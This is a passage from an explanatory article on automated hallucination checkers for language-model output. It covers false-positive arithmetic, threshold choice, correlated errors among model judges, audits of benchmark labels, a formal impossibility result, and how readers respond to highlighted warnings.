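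However, newer generators are not always more accurate. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests how faithfully models summarise documents. In its October 2026 figures, the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, which is more than a year older, had a rate of 5.6%.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people reviewed 300 verdicts by VeriScore. On the claims where the reviewers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

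The checker's error rates can also change with the generator. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested language models as judges of flawed answers. The judges' scores were an average of 17.8 points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers than when GPT-4o did, although an automatic test rated both sets of errors as equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed much the same. A published comparison can therefore help an operator choose a checker, but the operator still has to measure its error rates on text from the generator in use.

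### Stopping at any flag

Some systems stop or restart the answer whenever the checker flags a claim. If the checker has a 10% false positive rate and its false alarms are independent, a fully correct answer with 20 claims passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the system stops 88% of such answers. It stops 96% of answers with one hallucination among 20 claims, so it barely separates the two. To let 90% of the fully correct answers through, the false positive rate would again have to be about 0.5%.

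False alarms probably cluster in practice, for example in answers about obscure people, so more correct answers pass than if false alarms were independent. If they all fell in the same answers, 90% of correct answers would pass. Restarting the answer after a false alarm is a poor remedy, because with independent false alarms, even a generator that never made a mistake would need about eight attempts on average to get a 20-claim answer through.

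### Choosing a threshold

The example checker in the first section had 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate when it flagged only high scores. Flagging medium scores as well raised its recall to 85% and its false positive rate to 20%. Suppose it reads 10,000 claims, 200 of which are false.

| Threshold | Hallucinations flagged | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 120 | 490 |
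| High and medium scores | 170 | 1,960 |

The lower threshold catches 50 more hallucinations but adds 1,470 false alarms, about 29 for each extra catch. A pharmacist might accept 29 needless checks to find one wrong dose. The same threshold would be unreasonable in a system that deletes every flagged sentence, because it would delete about 29 more true statements for each additional false one it removed.

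The system's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the checker. If a flag triggers a search, a false alarm delays the answer by a few seconds. If it triggers a rewrite without new evidence, a false alarm can make a correct sentence wrong, as probably happened to GPT-4o's answers under Streaming-VR. If B is the benefit of catching a hallucination and C is the harm from a false alarm, acting on flags does more good than harm overall when the precision is above C/(B + C). At a precision of 12.5%, the benefit of one catch has to exceed the harm from seven false alarms.

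A second checker could review the first one's flags. If each checker had 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag 49% of hallucinations and 1% of correct claims. If 2% of claims were false, 50% of the claims flagged by both would be false, compared with 12.5% of those flagged by one checker. The gain would be smaller if the checkers tended to make the same mistakes.

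### When checking is easier than writing

Many designs assume that checking a claim is easier than writing it. This is true of many computable claims. For example, factoring a large number can be hard, but multiplying the factors to check the result is easy. Checking can also be easier when the checker is given the evidence, because reading a passage takes less knowledge than recalling a fact.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the evidence helps. The claims came from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and professional annotators labelled each one as supported, refuted or undecided. Six models then judged 1,738 of these claims with different amounts of help. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the models. Random guessing scores about 0.31.

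| What the checker receives | LLM-jp-4 (small, open) | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0.474 | 0.557 | 0.593 |
| The claim and the passage that the annotators used | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| The claim and extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage | 0.618 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| The claim, the passage, and the whole question and answer | 0.370 | 0.714 | 0.750 |

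With the right passage, the small model did better than either commercial model working from memory. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a paper from a competition on locating hallucinations, similarly reports that simple prompting with good context detected hallucinations more accurately than people did.

The last row shows a risk for real-time checks, which often include the surrounding answer so that the checker can tell who "he" is. Given only the passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported. Given the question and answer as well, it labelled 93% as supported, although it was instructed to use that text only to resolve references. The added text made all four open models in the test much less accurate. All six models were also 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details, though the difference was statistically significant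 for only three.

Checking a claim is no easier than writing it when both require knowledge the model lacks. If a model has never learned where a provincial painter was born, asking it to check the answer "Lyon" gives it no new information. A second model may not help either if it learned from the same web pages.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had been picking among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

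Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors. Faulty answer keys may explain part of that pattern, since two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong.

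Kim and colleagues then graded models against a judge model's answers instead of the real answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. Suppose a checker would itself wrongly answer half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and would give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would accept 30% of the generator's errors, so its recall could not exceed 70%, however carefully it compared the answers.

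Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of short texts. The models had to decide whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, and the number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

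k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation].

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The exact numbers may not carry over, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and the task is only part of fact-checking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different type of automatic judge.

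A correlation of 0.391 would remove most of the benefit of the second checker in the earlier example. Both checkers would flag 57% of hallucinations and 4.5% of correct claims, so 21% of the claims they both flag would be hallucinations, instead of 50%. A search or a calculation is a better second check than another model's judgment, because it adds information the first model lacks.

### Audits of checkers and their benchmarks

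The error rates in these calculations come from benchmarks, whose labels also contain mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labeling mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support.

1. Four language models judged every example. In 40% of cases, at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label.
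2. Three further model judgements tested whether the dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
3. People reviewed those 344. They found that the label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159 and the model was wrong in 68.

At least 6.7% of the labels were wrong, and another 9.1% of the examples had no clear answer. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" can refer to the same football club. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

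Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks, because they had already discarded about 42% of the original examples as unclear or impossible to verify. Their method also favours language models. It can find a wrong label only if one of the four models gives a different label, so mistakes that all four share with the benchmark go uncorrected. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models may make the same mistakes.

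Specialists can also be unreliable labellers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, mostly sentences with a deliberately inserted error. These experts judged 60.8% of the test items correctly. About four in five items were false, so calling every item unsupported would have scored higher. The result therefore mainly measures how easily experts overlook subtle errors. For a simpler task, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two agreed.

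Huang and colleagues also tested existing checkers on these reports, using GPT-4.1 to run each checker. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims and VeriScore 63%, often because a short search excerpt didn't contain the evidence. Their own system, which reads whole documents, rejected 12% and cost $1.16 per claim. SAFE had done much better on biographies in the test by Zhao and colleagues, so a checker's accuracy on simple facts poorly predicts its accuracy on research findings.

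Huang and colleagues reviewed the cases where their checker disagreed with the labels on two older benchmarks. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. Reviewing only disagreements cannot lower a checker's score, because it leaves out the cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

#### The wording of the instructions

A checker's false positive rate can depend heavily on what its prompt counts as a hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models each answer 300 questions, and had a person label the 900 responses as correct or hallucinated. Language models then judged the same responses using two prompts. With one, they checked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response. With the other, they counted a response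 as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. The table gives rates calculated from the published counts.

| Checker | False positive rate, "supported" prompt | False positive rate, "false" prompt | Recall, "supported" prompt | Recall, "false" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 89% | 86% |
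| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 5% | 73% | 35% |

GPT-5.4 applied the first prompt literally and rejected correct answers that added a true detail. If the reference answer is only "Warsaw", for example, it doesn't support the year in the response "Warsaw, in 1867". With the second prompt, the three stronger checkers had false positive rates of 11% to 15%, close to the 10% assumed above, but Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the four, missed most hallucinations. The human labels are imperfect too, though a second annotator agreed well with the first on a sample of 300 (a kappa of 0.81).

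The same ambiguity affects benchmarks for answers based on documents. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of such answers, counts a detail as hallucinated if the document doesn't mention it, even if the detail may be true, though it gives these cases an extra label. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a revised set. The two sets differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original labels marked no hallucination. In one, the source reported 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Labels made by models can instead mark too many hallucinations. *LEMON* (2026) used a language model to label more answers in the same format, and an inspection found mainly false alarms and few clear misses.

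Wrong labels also limit how precisely a benchmark can measure a good checker. If nearly 7% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect checker would seem to make mistakes, so the benchmark can't establish whether a checker has the 0.5% false positive rate needed for a very accurate generator.

### An impossibility result

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited time and computing power. In their formal setting, the detector has a list of candidate "languages". Each language is a set of statements that might be the whole truth, and one of them, K, is. G is the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

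At each step, the detector receives a true statement. Statements can repeat, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to a candidate set, and then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards.

#### Why correct examples are not enough

Suppose a hotel has either a finite number of rooms or infinitely many, and a model claims that Room 1, Room 2 and every later room exist. The detector sees only true statements such as "Room 1 exists". An opponent who chooses the order of the statements can defeat any detector:

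1. The opponent repeats "Room 1 exists" until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector has to guess this eventually, because the hotel may have only one room.
2. The opponent reveals Room 2 and repeats the known rooms until the detector makes the same guess again.
3. The opponent continues in this way for ever. Every room appears, so the hotel is infinite and all the model's claims are true, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong guess.

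The detector can't distinguish a room that doesn't exist from one that nobody has mentioned yet. Karbasi and colleagues prove more generally that detection is possible for a list of candidate sets exactly when a learner could work out K from true statements alone. Earlier work by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most such lists.

The proof is simple in one direction, because a detector that has identified K can compare it with G on a growing list of statements. In the other direction, the learner runs the detector on each candidate set as if that set were the model's output. The learner drops candidates that lack a known true statement, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain all of K and something false, so the first candidate left is K.

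#### What labelled errors change

Now suppose the detector sees every possible statement in turn, each labelled true or false. It guesses that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a statement in G labelled "false". Such a statement will eventually appear if and only if the model hallucinates, so detection is possible for every list of candidate sets. In the hotel example, the label "false" on "Room 6 exists" is enough to settle whether the model hallucinates.

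#### How far the result applies

Karbasi and colleagues see the theorems as support for training on expert feedback. The theorems explain why true text alone is a weak basis for a detector. But the impossibility result doesn't apply to most of the checkers described here, which also have labelled errors, retrieved evidence or a program that computes the answer.

The formal question, whether a model ever hallucinates, is also different from the practical one. Current models are already known to hallucinate, and an operator needs to know which claims in a particular answer are false. The positive theorem helps little with that, because its detector only looks up labels it has already seen and never has to classify a new statement. The theorem also sets no limit on how long detection takes and assumes that every label is right. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector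 needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong, as the audits show they often are.

### How readers respond to warnings

When a system shows its flags instead of acting on them, the reader has to decide what to do. *HILL* (2024), which describes an interface to help users spot hallucinations, sets the goal of "appropriate reliance", meaning that users follow correct output but not incorrect output. Highlights can fail at this if readers ignore them after too many false alarms or stop checking text that isn't highlighted.

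There is little experimental evidence on either risk. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), untrained participants rated genuine and hallucinated answers, some of them with a warning about possible errors. The warning increased dislikes but barely changed likes and shares. A general warning also doesn't show the reader which claim to check.

People who have encountered hallucinations don't seem to distrust everything a language model writes. In a qualitative study of 192 participants, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found that trust varied with the context and with people's expertise and earlier experiences. The study had no controlled comparison, so it can't show whether their trust matched the actual risk.

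Huang and colleagues had experts judge hidden test items alone, then review an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. Experts accepted the agent's correction in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their own verdict in 83% of the cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. When both were wrong, the expert never found the right answer. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. No group looked at the claims again without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from the repeated review itself. The experts also saw evidence and had time to weigh it, unlike someone who sees only a coloured word in a chat window.

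*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. This is the developers' caution rather than a measured effect. The danger is greatest with confident hallucinations because they get low uncertainty scores.

Whether this false reassurance outweighs the benefit depends on what readers would have done without highlights. In the 60-claim answer with 18 hallucinations, suppose a careful reader would have found nine unaided. If highlights lead the same reader to check only the marked claims, and the reader judges each of them correctly, the number found rises to 12.6 with a checker that has 70% recall but falls to 7.2 with one that has 40% recall. Either checker helps a reader who would otherwise have checked nothing.

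An interface can reduce the risk by marking what the checker did with each claim. It should visibly distinguish sentences that a search has confirmed, sentences that the checker passed only because of low uncertainty, and sentences that nobody has checked.
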